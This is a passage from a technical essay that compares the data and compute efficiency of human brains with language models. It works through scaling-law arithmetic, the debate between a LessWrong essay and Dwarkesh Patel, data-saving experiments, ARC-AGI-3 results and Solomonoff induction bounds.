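The largest of the seven factors, and the one with the most detailed calculation, is the brain's shortage of data relative to its number of parameters. Language models make the best use of their training compute at about 20 tokens per parameter. If a synapse counts as a parameter and each second of life as one data point, a 30-year-old has one data point for every 100,000 parameters. Reaching 20 data points per synapse would take 2e15 seconds, or about 63 million years. Davidson and Houlden think this imbalance is a biological constraint, because animals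 don't live long enough to gather more experience.

The scaling law gives the size of the saving. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, the two penalties for a brain with 1e14 parameters and 1e9 tokens are

A/N^a = 406.4 / (1e14)^0.34 ≈ 0.007

B/D^b = 410.7 / (1e9)^0.28 ≈ 1.240

Together they put the loss 1.247 nats above the floor, and almost all of that comes from the shortage of data. By this formula, a brain with a thousandth as many synapses would have a loss only about 0.07 nats higher.

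The next step is to find the cheapest model with the same loss. Compute is proportional to N times D, so making the model 1% larger costs as much as adding 1% more data. At the cheapest combination these two changes must also reduce the loss equally, or it would pay to move compute from one to the other. That condition is

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

With the two penalties still adding up to 1.247, the parameter penalty has to be 0.563 and the data penalty 0.684. Solving for the size of the model and its data gives

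N = (406.4 / 0.563)^(1/0.34) ≈ 2.5e8

D = (410.7 / 0.684)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.4e9

So the match that needs the least compute has 250 million parameters and learns from 8.4 billion tokens. Training it takes 6ND, or 1.3e19 FLOP. The same formula gives 6e23 FLOP for the brain, which is about 47,000 times as much, or 4.7 OOMs more.

Forethought first estimated the saving from a graph at more than 5 orders of magnitude. Tamay Besiroglu, who led the re-fit of the scaling law, then wrote code to compute it and found 4.5. The difference between 4.5 and 4.7 is probably mostly rounding, since using the unrounded data exponent, 0.2849, lowers 4.7 to just under 4.6. Other fits of the formula give nearly the same result.

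| Constants | Loss above the floor (nats) | Parameters of the matching model | Tokens | Saving (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.25 | 2.5e8 | 8.4e9 | 4.7 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.07 | 2.9e8 | 7.0e9 | 4.7 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, C4 text | 1.00 | 3.6e8 | 7.0e9 | 4.6 |

The arithmetic is correct, but something is wrong with applying it to the brain. A consumer graphics card could train the matching model in about a day and a half, and no one thinks the result would equal a person.

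The same problem appears in the upward direction. The formula puts the brain's compute at 6e23 FLOP, almost exactly what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. With the re-fitted constants, the best model for that compute has 74 billion parameters and trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is very nearly Chinchilla. If the formula described brains, a brain with the best balance of size and data would be something like Chinchilla, and a brain with its present balance would need about 4.6 OOMs more compute to do as well. But adult professionals can do jobs that Chinchilla can't, so the formula can't describe the brain with anything like these constants.

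Davidson and Houlden say that the brain's best ratio of data to size might be completely different from a language model's, which is presumably why their range starts at 10x and not at 10,000x. If the brain learns more from each data point, so that a second of human experience is worth many tokens, the re-fitted formula, if it otherwise holds, implies that the brain is closer to a good balance of data and size than it looks and would gain less from more data.

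| Tokens' worth of learning per second of life | Saving from a better balance (OOMs) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0 |

People achieve more with 1e9 seconds of experience than Chinchilla did with 1.4e12 tokens, so a second is probably worth at least 1,000 tokens. That would make the saving at most 1.7 OOMs, or a factor of 50. With 1e15 synapses, the top of Carlsmith's range, the limit would be 2.6 OOMs, or a factor of 400. These figures assume that the brain's learning curve has the same shape as a transformer's, which nobody has established. Still, the more efficiently people learn from data, the weaker the argument that they have far too little of it. The 100,000x at the top of Forethought's range requires a second of human experience to be worth hardly more than one token.

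Without this factor, the other six still multiply to between 3 and 9 OOMs, so the top of the range, which Davidson and Houlden had already cut to 10, would hardly move. But it would then rest entirely on factors backed by much less calculation.

### The dispute over the ranges

Only the estimates for the brain's shortage of data, irrelevant experience and variation between people include any arithmetic. The ranges for data quality, physical constraints, better algorithms and coordination are guesses, and together they contribute between 2 and 7 OOMs. Davidson says he asked various people how learning might improve beyond the brain and how large each gain could be, then had others review the answers. He added better algorithms after a reviewer pointed out that the list could be missing fundamental improvements. He says this item stands in for all other possible improvements and calls it especially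 ungrounded.

When Forethought published the paper, one reader objected that its model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The reader asked why better data should give at most 300x and not 3,000x or 3 million, and why better algorithms should stop at 30x. The known physical limits on computation barely constrain either figure. The reader also worried that the formal presentation would make people think the forecast had much more evidence behind it than it did. Another reader added that the forecast depends almost entirely on a guess about how many orders of magnitude of improvement remain.

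Davidson accepted a good deal of this. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than his range and said he had probably underestimated it. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate. He also added several warnings to the paper. In the introduction he now calls the analysis "necessarily speculative", and in the summary he describes the distance to the limits as "a massive remaining uncertainty". In the discussion of the seven factors, he concedes that some, such as physical constraints and fundamental improvements, are "plausibly even bigger than our upper estimate".

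He argued that the guesses contain some information, because the interviews might have turned up no important way to improve on the brain, and they turned up several that could bring large gains. That is a fair reply to the claim that the list is worthless, but it is much better evidence that the gains exist than that they are large. The people he interviewed could all see that a brain can't share weights, but none of them had a way to measure how much it would gain if it could.

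Another reader thought the top of the range might be too low, and noticed that the upper figures multiplied to 14 OOMs, not the 12 given in an early version of the paper. Davidson corrected the sum but left the reduced figure at 10. The reader didn't think 14 OOMs was so extreme for the limits of any technology, and pointed out that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the 14 OOMs would start from the brain. As a fairer comparison, he estimated how far energy efficiency could improve on the brain's. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP per joule, about 6 OOMs short of the limit from Landauer's principle. This gives a useful sense of scale, but room to improve energy efficiency doesn't imply the same room to improve learning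 efficiency.

Forethought cites past progress in AI as a reason to doubt its own estimate. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and it did not find a much larger gain over any period. But the same reader observed that matching GPT-2 with less compute is downward progress, which reaches hard limits sooner, while the 4 to 10 OOMs refer to upward progress, meaning better models from the same compute. Davidson agreed that this weakens the objection and said that he knew of no data on upward gains. He suggested measuring them by training the best possible model today with the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-2, then estimating how much compute a model that good would have needed with the methods of GPT-2's time.

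The low end of the range is also open to question, because it assumes that each of the seven factors gives at least a threefold gain, and little in the paper rules out a smaller one. If the four factors that rest on guesses contributed nothing, the low end would fall from 4 OOMs to 2. If the brain's shortage of data also turned out not to be real, it would fall to 1. It is hard to argue for zero, because some people learn far more than others from similar schooling, with brains that are about the same size and use about the same power. The average brain therefore can't be at the limit of learning efficiency. But the differences between people are evidence only for a gain of a few times, so the larger figures need other support.

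## The case that humans save data by spending compute

By adulthood a person has heard and read a few hundred million words, while developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens. The brain might have a much better learning algorithm, which engineers could one day copy to save both data and compute. Or people might need less data because their brains do far more computation on each piece of it. In that case machines could learn from less data too, but only by using more compute, and the gap would be poor evidence that better software can make training cheaper.

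*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the second explanation. It attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, small models, a kind of learning that models lack, and the assumptions people inherit. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues against explanations of this kind in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He thinks people learn along a different curve from current models, and that making the models bigger can't close the gap.

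### Counts of human and machine data

Patel assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day, or about 105,000 hours, that comes to roughly 200 million words. The LessWrong essay gives a figure of about 100 million by age 12. Patel puts the training data for models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and the essay lists openly released models trained on about 15 trillion (DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1) to 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout).

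| What the count includes | Person | Large model | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by adulthood (Patel) | 200 million | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | Model, by 50,000 to over 1,000,000 times |
| Words by age 12 (LessWrong essay) | 100 million | 15 to 40 trillion tokens | Model, by 150,000 to 400,000 times |
| Words and senses by adulthood (Patel) | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | Model, by very roughly 1,000 times |
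| Sight by age 12 (LessWrong essay) | 2.4e15 bits | 1.6e14 bits of text | Child, by 15 times |

The first two rows give nearly the same gap, although the essay puts it at roughly four orders of magnitude when its numbers give more than five. The last two rows differ even on which side has more data.

The essay's figure for sight corrects an older one by Yann LeCun, who multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second and 16,000 waking hours. That comes to about 1.15e15 bytes by the age of four, 57 times the size of a 10-trillion-token text collection. But measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second rather than 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the essay counts the second eye as adding only 20% more information. One eye's million fibres at 10 bits per second, plus 20% for the second eye, carry 1.2e7 bits per second,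 or 2.4e15 bits over the 2e8 seconds that a child is awake before turning 12. By comparison, 40 trillion tokens at about 4 bits each come to 1.6e14 bits.

At 4 bits per token, this counts each second of sight as 3 million tokens. Patel doesn't show how he got his figure, but spread over 18 years it implies between 25 and 2,500 tokens per second. So most of the disagreement is about how much of what the eye sends to the brain counts as data. A child who looks at the same wall for an hour receives 4e10 bits and learns almost nothing, and the essay acknowledges that its count includes this kind of repetition.

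In a comment on the essay, Byrnes added that a fair comparison would also count the images that developers train their models on. He and Patel both doubt that sensory data explains much, because people who are blind or deaf from birth are generally as intelligent as everyone else. Comparing word counts is therefore the more reliable of the two methods, but it leaves out nearly everything a child experiences.

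### Learning to drive

Driving is a popular example of the gap. A teenager needs 20 or 30 hours of practice, whereas companies train self-driving systems for years. According to the LessWrong essay, though, the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people, and only has to adapt that knowledge to driving. People rely heavily on such knowledge even in video games, and play much worse when researchers disguise the ladders and enemies.

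Patel replies that counting all 16 years still leaves a gap of 3 to 4 OOMs. A rough calculation supports this for Tesla, whose customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the waking hours in 16 years. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come to only about 70 times those waking hours, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

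The essay attributes much of the remaining gap to the small size of the network in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while the human brain has around 150 trillion synapses. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is more than 4,000 times as large. A smaller network needs more data to reach the same performance, so Tesla may be using billions of miles of driving data to make up for a small computer.

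Byrnes thinks this misses the point, because no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, since that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing but doubts that the general-purpose approach would be easy, partly because the resulting system wouldn't fit in a car. He gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though it would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. Nobody has run either experiment, and two years of driving would still be several hundred times what a teenager needs.

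Patel's second argument is harder to answer by pointing to a person's earlier experience. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but a language model that has already read most of the internet still seems to need hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new professional skill. Developers also have it attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. The essay's best reply is that new text has been plentiful, so developers have had little reason to learn as much as possible from each example, and their present methods may be poor evidence of how much data a model needs. That reply becomes less convincing as developers spend billions of dollars a year on expert data, because the expense gives them a strong reason to find methods that need less of it.

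### How much data would infinitely many parameters save?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model. The essay compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a factor of 15. Patel uses 100 trillion synapses and 5 trillion parameters, a factor of 20. He says that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed by only a factor of about 10.

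He doesn't show the calculation, but it follows from the scaling law. In a model that makes the best use of its training compute, a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, so the penalty for limited size is b/a times the penalty for limited data. Together they come to

(1 + b/a) × B/D^b

With infinitely many parameters the first penalty disappears. To keep the loss the same, the data penalty can grow to fill the whole amount, so the smaller quantity of data, D', satisfies

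B/D'^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and the saving is

D/D' = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82^(3.57), or about 8.5. The re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 7.1, as do the constants for C4 text. The result doesn't depend on A, B or the size of the original model, because they cancel out.

Even this saving is expensive, as the re-fitted constants show.

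| Parameters, compared with the compute-optimal model | Reduction in data | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 5.3 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 times | 160 times |
| Infinitely many | 7.1 times | No limit |

A model 15 or 20 times as large would match the brain on these counts and need about a quarter of the data. If the formula is right, the brain's size explains very little of a gap of 50,000 times or more.

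The result depends on starting from a compute-optimal model, which many small models aren't. For example, when a model with 10 billion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens (2,000 per parameter), most of its reducible loss comes from its small size. With infinitely many parameters, it would reach the same loss with about 1/175 of the data. That would still be 114 billion tokens, several hundred times as many words as a person needs.

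Patel concludes that humans must be on a different scaling curve. Given his calculation, just enlarging current models and training them in the usual way is unlikely to achieve human sample efficiency. But the calculation can't show how much data another architecture or training method would need, or whether a better method would need more or less compute.

Patel's readers also objected that the calculation holds loss constant, but people are worse than language models at predicting the next token. A person therefore doesn't match a model's loss with less data, but matches or exceeds its abilities in other ways. Another reader pointed out that a small improvement in loss can sometimes greatly improve a model's abilities, which might include learning new things from few examples. These objections weaken the comparison with people but don't change the calculation for models.

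### Experiments that spend compute to save data

Kim and colleagues tested a different method directly, using 200 million tokens, about as many as the words Patel thinks a person meets before adulthood. For that much data, the re-fitted scaling law predicts a loss of 3.73 nats with infinitely many parameters, and the usual recipe reached 3.75. The close match is partly luck, since the text was different. Stronger weight decay lowered the estimated limit for one very large model to 3.43, and averaging many such models lowered it to 3.17. So a change of method can lower the limit below the one Patel's calculation assumes.

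But 3.17 nats is still poor compared with the 1.89 to 1.96 that Kim and colleagues estimated, by extrapolation, as the lowest possible loss with unlimited data. A person becomes a competent adult on about this many words, plus everything else a childhood provides, while the best method known for spending unlimited compute on the same number of words produces a weak language model.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. As the data grew, the loss fell at nearly the same rate under all their recipes, which suggests that the best one would keep its roughly fivefold advantage at larger scales. This matters to developers because web text grows by about 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold.

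Kim and colleagues' largest saving in data came from further training of a finished model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. A combination of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, so they report a 17.5-fold saving. However, that model used the original training settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, about half of the total improvement. Part of the 17.5-fold saving therefore came from better settings, which required little or no extra compute.

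Mandal and colleagues achieved a 13-fold data saving in 2026 by making repeated passes over the data. Developers can also use compute to write new training text, as Yang and colleagues did in 2025 with a method the LessWrong essay describes. They found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to write one from the other. They then used that model to produce more documents on the same subjects, and trained new models of 3 and 6 billion parameters on a mix of the original and generated text. On question-answering tests, the new models gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. The extra compute went into matching the documents, training the first model and generating the text.

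Some ways of saving data don't require more compute. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work the essay also covers, first trained a language model on about 160 million tokens from simple, wordless grid patterns that change according to hidden rules. When the model then trained on ordinary text, it reached a given loss 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation. It also did better than a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The essay treats such cases as easy gains that researchers will eventually use up, after which saving data will increasingly require more compute. That may be right, but nobody knows how many easy gains remain.

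Apart from the mathematical training, these methods reduce the data needed by up to about one order of magnitude, while the gap in words is about five orders of magnitude. If people close the rest by computing more on each word, no published experiment has come close to reproducing how they do it.

### Learning from imagined experience

The essay's main candidate for what is missing is model-based reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. A model-based one also learns to predict the results of its actions, and can then practise on its own predictions. An hour of real experience can supply many hours of practice, but making the predictions takes additional compute.

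EfficientZero, which plays video games, is a well-known example. It compresses each screen into an internal description and learns to predict how each possible action will change that description and what reward will follow. Before a move, it uses these predictions to search through sequences of actions and picks one with a good predicted outcome. It then trains itself to choose such moves directly. EfficientZero V2 (2024) reduces the computation needed for the search by sampling a few actions and repeatedly dropping the weaker ones. It also learns again from old experience, using its improved predictions.

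The second version played 26 Atari games, with about two hours of real play in each. According to the essay, its median score was 1.29 times a human tester's and its mean score 2.43 times, and it beat the human score in 15 games. A few very high scores raised the mean a lot, such as 62,000 points in Asterix against the tester's 8,500. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore, it scored 100 points against the tester's 70,000. So a machine can learn quick arcade games from as little play as a person needs, but it still does badly where a person would know what to look for.

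Dreamer 4 (2025) went further by learning to mine diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes thousands of steps, without playing the real game during training. It first learned to predict the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised entirely inside its predictions. Earlier systems had used 100 times as much data and done worse.

Byrnes thinks such results have little to do with the difference between people and machines. His example is AlphaZero, which learned from 40 million games against itself. Even if someone showed that it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would still consider the total of 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person replaying a memory pays little attention to anything else, so replay in people replaces new experience rather than adding to it. The same objection applies to training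 a language model repeatedly on the same text.

How much this matters depends on how fast people can imagine things. If they replay events at the speed at which they happened, a 30-year life contains only 1e9 seconds of real and imagined experience combined. That isn't enough to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude. One commenter suggested that most mental simulation might be unconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than real life, which would answer this objection to the essay's explanation. Byrnes said he didn't find this plausible.

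EfficientZero V2 therefore shows that engineers can use more compute to learn from less real data, which is useful when real data is scarce, as in robotics. It is weaker evidence that the brain saves data in the same way. It also doesn't show that developers of language models are missing an equally large saving. They mostly apply reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily run and check a real attempt, so there is less to gain from imagining one.

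### Learning within a task

So far, learning has meant changing a model's parameters during training, but a trained language model can also learn while its parameters stay fixed. For example, it can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly as soon as a user shows it the manual. The information stays in the model's working context, and the model's earlier training determines how well it can use that information. Human adults do something similar when they pick up the rules of a new card game in a few minutes.

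ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures this second kind of learning. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private, according to *Schema* (2026). The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions players need to solve a game they have not seen before.

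The score on each level is the squared ratio of the human's number of actions to the player's. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore keeps only 25% of the credit. Reasoning between actions doesn't count, as The Decoder notes, so a system can try out a thousand moves in its reasoning before making one. The score therefore rewards saving experience but doesn't penalize using more compute, although the foundation's paper presents the count of actions as a single measure that covers data, time, compute and risk.

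Each ARC-AGI-3 game can be solved by some people, but not necessarily by most. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC Prize's study of 458 members of the public, in which at least two people beat each game, usually out of about ten who tried. In the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players beat one game, while only 2 of 14 beat another. ARC Prize first compared machines with the second-best human player and later switched to the median player on each level, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

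Machines have improved quickly on this test. R&D World reports that the highest early score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

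Press reports often compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the older model got 7.8% with the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. The harness does affect scores, however. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. Some of the low scores therefore reflected poor memory of what the model had already worked out.

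Within a task, GPT-6 Astra learns at least as efficiently as a typical person, measured in actions. R&D World reports that with the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average. This supports the essay's claim that a system with rich enough knowledge can learn a new abstract pattern from few examples. It doesn't answer Patel's complaint about the data developers use to give a model that knowledge. Keeping the games hidden also doesn't prevent a developer from training on many others of the same kind, and the games are small and predictable compared with most jobs.

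The costs show that saving data and saving compute can go together. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and scored 38.6%. At maximum effort it cost only $26,098 and scored 62.7%, because it chose better moves, so it needed fewer of them and processed less text overall. The maximum-effort run still cost about $475 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid each human player about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved.

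### Does the brain use more compute?

The brain seems to use more compute per word than language models. The central estimate for a lifetime of learning is 1e24 FLOP, which, divided over 200 million words, is 5e15 FLOP per word. Chinchilla's training took about 4.2e11 FLOP per token, roughly 12,000 times less. Grok 4's training took an estimated 5e26 FLOP. If it trained on 40 trillion tokens, it would have used about 1.3e13 FLOP per token, 400 times less than the brain.

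But on the central estimate, the brain's total compute is 500 times smaller than Grok 4's, so a person learns from fewer words and with less computation altogether. Using more compute per word can explain why people need less data, but it doesn't imply that an equally efficient machine would need more total compute than developers already use. The LessWrong essay predicts that it would, because most known ways to save data use more compute. This is evidence about known methods, and the brain may use one that researchers haven't found.

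The essay's case would be stronger if the brain performed more than 5e17 FLOP per second, the rate at which a lifetime matches Grok 4's training. Humans would then be using more compute to learn from less data. The essay hints at a rate this high by citing a neural network, five to eight layers deep, that imitates a single neuron, but it also acknowledges that much of the neuron's complexity may do nothing useful.

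A related view goes further and treats total training compute as the main cause of differences in intelligence, among animals as well as machines. Its supporters estimate this total by multiplying a system's computing rate by the length of its training. They get about 1e11 operations for a roundworm, 1e17 for a honey bee, 5e17 for AlexNet, 2e22 for a raven, 3e23 for GPT-3 and 1e25 for a human. More compute generally goes with more ability, and the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain that is larger and learns for longer. If compute explains nearly all the differences in intelligence, there may be little to gain from better software.

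The comparison can't support a conclusion that strong. The list spans 14 orders of magnitude from the roundworm to the human, so a system whose software was 100 or even 1,000 times less efficient would hardly change position. Nobody has a common scale of intelligence for ravens and language models, so the ranking relies on judgement where the systems differ most. Grok 4's estimated training compute is 50 times the human figure used here, yet it can't do everything a human adult can. Compute clearly matters a great deal, but a software gap of 2 or 3 orders of magnitude between machines and brains would fit this evidence as well as no gap.

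## How little data an ideal learner needs

People and language models could both waste most of the data they receive, so neither is a reliable guide to how little data learning takes. Theorists therefore also compare learners with an ideal one, which has unlimited computation and makes the best possible use of every observation. The ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964 considers every hypothesis a computer can express. It predicts a source almost as well as someone who knows exactly how the source works. Its total shortfall, even over an endless sequence, is at most the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source.

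### A mixture of hypotheses

A hypothesis here is anything that gives a probability to each possible next observation, given the observations so far. A learner that doesn't know which hypothesis is right gives each one a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Its probability for a whole sequence x is then the weighted average

ξ(x) = sum over all hypotheses ν of w_ν × ν(x)

where w_ν is the prior weight of hypothesis ν and ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to x. As observations arrive, hypotheses that predicted them well gain weight and the others lose it.

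*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses the example of a learner that watches ravens to show how much the prior matters. Suppose the learner starts by treating every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely. After n black ravens in a row, it has given the whole sequence a probability of 1/(n + 1). For 1,000 ravens, that is a total loss of about 10 bits, whereas a learner that knew all ravens are black would have lost nothing. The loss keeps growing, and the learner never comes to believe that all ravens are black, because its prior gives each exact proportion zero probability.

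If the learner instead gives half of its prior weight to the hypothesis that all ravens are black and spreads the other half as before, its total loss can never exceed 1 bit while the ravens stay black. After 100 black ravens, it is 99% sure that all ravens are black. If a white raven then turns up, its total loss is only one bit more than it would have been under the earlier prior. But someone had to choose that hypothesis for special treatment, and Solomonoff wanted a rule that would make such choices for any subject.

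### Every program, weighted by its length

Solomonoff's rule is to include every computable hypothesis and give more weight to those with shorter programs. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and write its program by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^-ℓ. The probability that the machine's output begins with x is therefore

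M(x) = sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where programs that differ only in unused bits at the end count once. A program that is one bit longer than another gets half its weight, and one that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth. The shortest program usually makes up most of the sum, as *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) notes.

Many sources are partly random, so the same learner is easier to write as a mixture of probability distributions. Each distribution ν gets the weight 2^-K(ν), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. The K of a string is likewise the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it is very small for the digits "01" repeated a million times. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a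 K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

### The K-bit bound

The bound on the ideal learner's loss takes only a few lines to prove. Let μ be the true source and K the length of its shortest program. Every term in the mixture is zero or positive, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for μ:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^-K × μ(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

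log2(1/ξ(x)) − log2(1/μ(x)) ≤ K

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the first term on the left is the learner's total loss in bits. The second is the total loss of a predictor that knows the source. The difference between them, the learner's excess loss, is at most K bits for every sequence, however long.

The same argument works for any prior, with log2(1/w_μ) in place of K, where w_μ is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. A learner that starts with a thousand equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, loses at most 10 bits more than a learner that already knows which one is true. With a million hypotheses, it loses at most 20 bits more.

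In 1978 Solomonoff proved a related bound on the error in the learner's probabilities. The squared error at each step is the sum, over every possible symbol, of the squared difference between the learner's probability and the true one. Its expected total over an infinite sequence is at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69K. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) derives this bound from the previous one, using the fact that the squared error can't exceed ln 2 times the excess loss in bits. If K is 1,000 bits, the expected total is at most about 693, so on average the squared error can exceed 0.01 at no more than about 69,000 positions of an infinite sequence.

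If a source produces zeros and ones with no randomness, a learner that always guesses the symbol it considers more likely makes at most K mistakes. Each mistake adds at least one bit to its total prediction loss, which is at most K bits.

### A billion-bit source compared with the scaling law

Suppose the shortest program for human writing is 1e9 bits long, or 125 megabytes. Over 1e13 tokens, the ideal learner's excess loss would average at most 1e-4 bits per token. We can estimate the corresponding figure for a language model from the data penalty in the scaling law, B/D^b. If the model's excess loss followed this formula as it read, the total after D tokens would be

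B × D^(1−b) / (1−b)

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, this is 410.7 × (1e13)^0.72 / 0.72, or 1.3e12 nats, which is about 1.9e12 bits.

| Learner | Total excess over 1e13 tokens (bits) | Average per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner, if K is 1e9 | At most 1e9 | At most 0.0001 |
| Scaling law, Hoffmann and colleagues as printed | 1.9e12 | 0.19 |
| Scaling law, Besiroglu and colleagues | 8.3e11 | 0.08 |
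| Scaling law, Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.5e11 | 0.09 |

This comparison is only rough because the scaling law describes finished runs. Developers plan each run for a certain number of tokens and shrink the parameter updates towards the end, which lowers the loss. A model partway through a long run hasn't yet had this reduction, so its excess loss would be larger than the formula gives. The calculation also leaves out the loss added by the model's finite size.

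An ideal learner would need about three orders of magnitude less data. After 1e13 tokens, the re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a data penalty of 0.053 bits per token. The ideal learner's average excess would fall to that level within 1.9e10 tokens, about 500 times fewer. With the printed constants, the ratio is nearly 1,400.

A person who reads and hears 200 million words has much less data than that. For a billion-bit source, the bound would allow an average excess of up to 5 bits per word, which guarantees very little. To guarantee at most 0.1 bits per word, K could be no more than 2e7 bits, or 2.5 megabytes. Prior knowledge reduces the relevant K, which is then the length of the shortest program that can use this knowledge without containing it. A person's senses and inherited brain structure could lower K in this way. But people predict text worse than language models do, so their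 excess may not be anywhere near as low as 0.1 bits per word.

### Why human writing may need a long program

Nobody knows K for human writing, and it could be far more than 1e9 bits. The rules of grammar may be fairly short, but writing also contains an enormous number of facts that don't follow from any rule. For example, a date of birth within a known century takes about 15 bits to specify, and you can rarely work it out from the rest of a person's life story. A billion facts of that size would take 1.5e10 bits, 15 times the 1e9 assumed above.

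A learner can't predict a fact the first time it appears if nothing earlier implies it. It has to learn such facts one by one, and can only predict them better when they appear again. Many facts are rare, so even an ideal learner would keep improving slowly for as long as new text arrived. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Marcus Hutter, who showed that under certain assumptions the data alone can produce learning curves with the power-law shape of a scaling law. If human writing meets those assumptions, part of the slowness of language models' improvement comes from the text, and no training method could remove it.

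Chinchilla gives a rough upper limit on K. Its 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, total about 1.1e12 bits, so a program of roughly that length can predict text as well as Chinchilla does. A much shorter one may exist. If K were 1e12, the ideal learner's excess over 1e13 tokens could average up to 0.1 bits per token, about the same as the scaling law gives, and the bound would guarantee no advantage over existing methods. Nobody has measured K, so it is unknown whether the bound guarantees a thousandfold saving or none.

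The bound also applies to hypotheses that are only approximately right. The ideal learner's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν by at most K(ν) bits, the length of the shortest program that computes ν. A program that contains grammar but no facts is short and predicts moderately well, while one that also contains an encyclopedia is longer and predicts better. For any amount of text, the ideal learner's total loss is no greater than the lowest sum of program length and loss among all the hypotheses.

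### Minimum description length

Jorma Rissanen turned this compromise into a practical method, which he developed from 1978 onwards. His minimum description length principle is to choose the hypothesis that gives the smallest total for

(bits to describe the hypothesis) + (bits to describe the data using the hypothesis)

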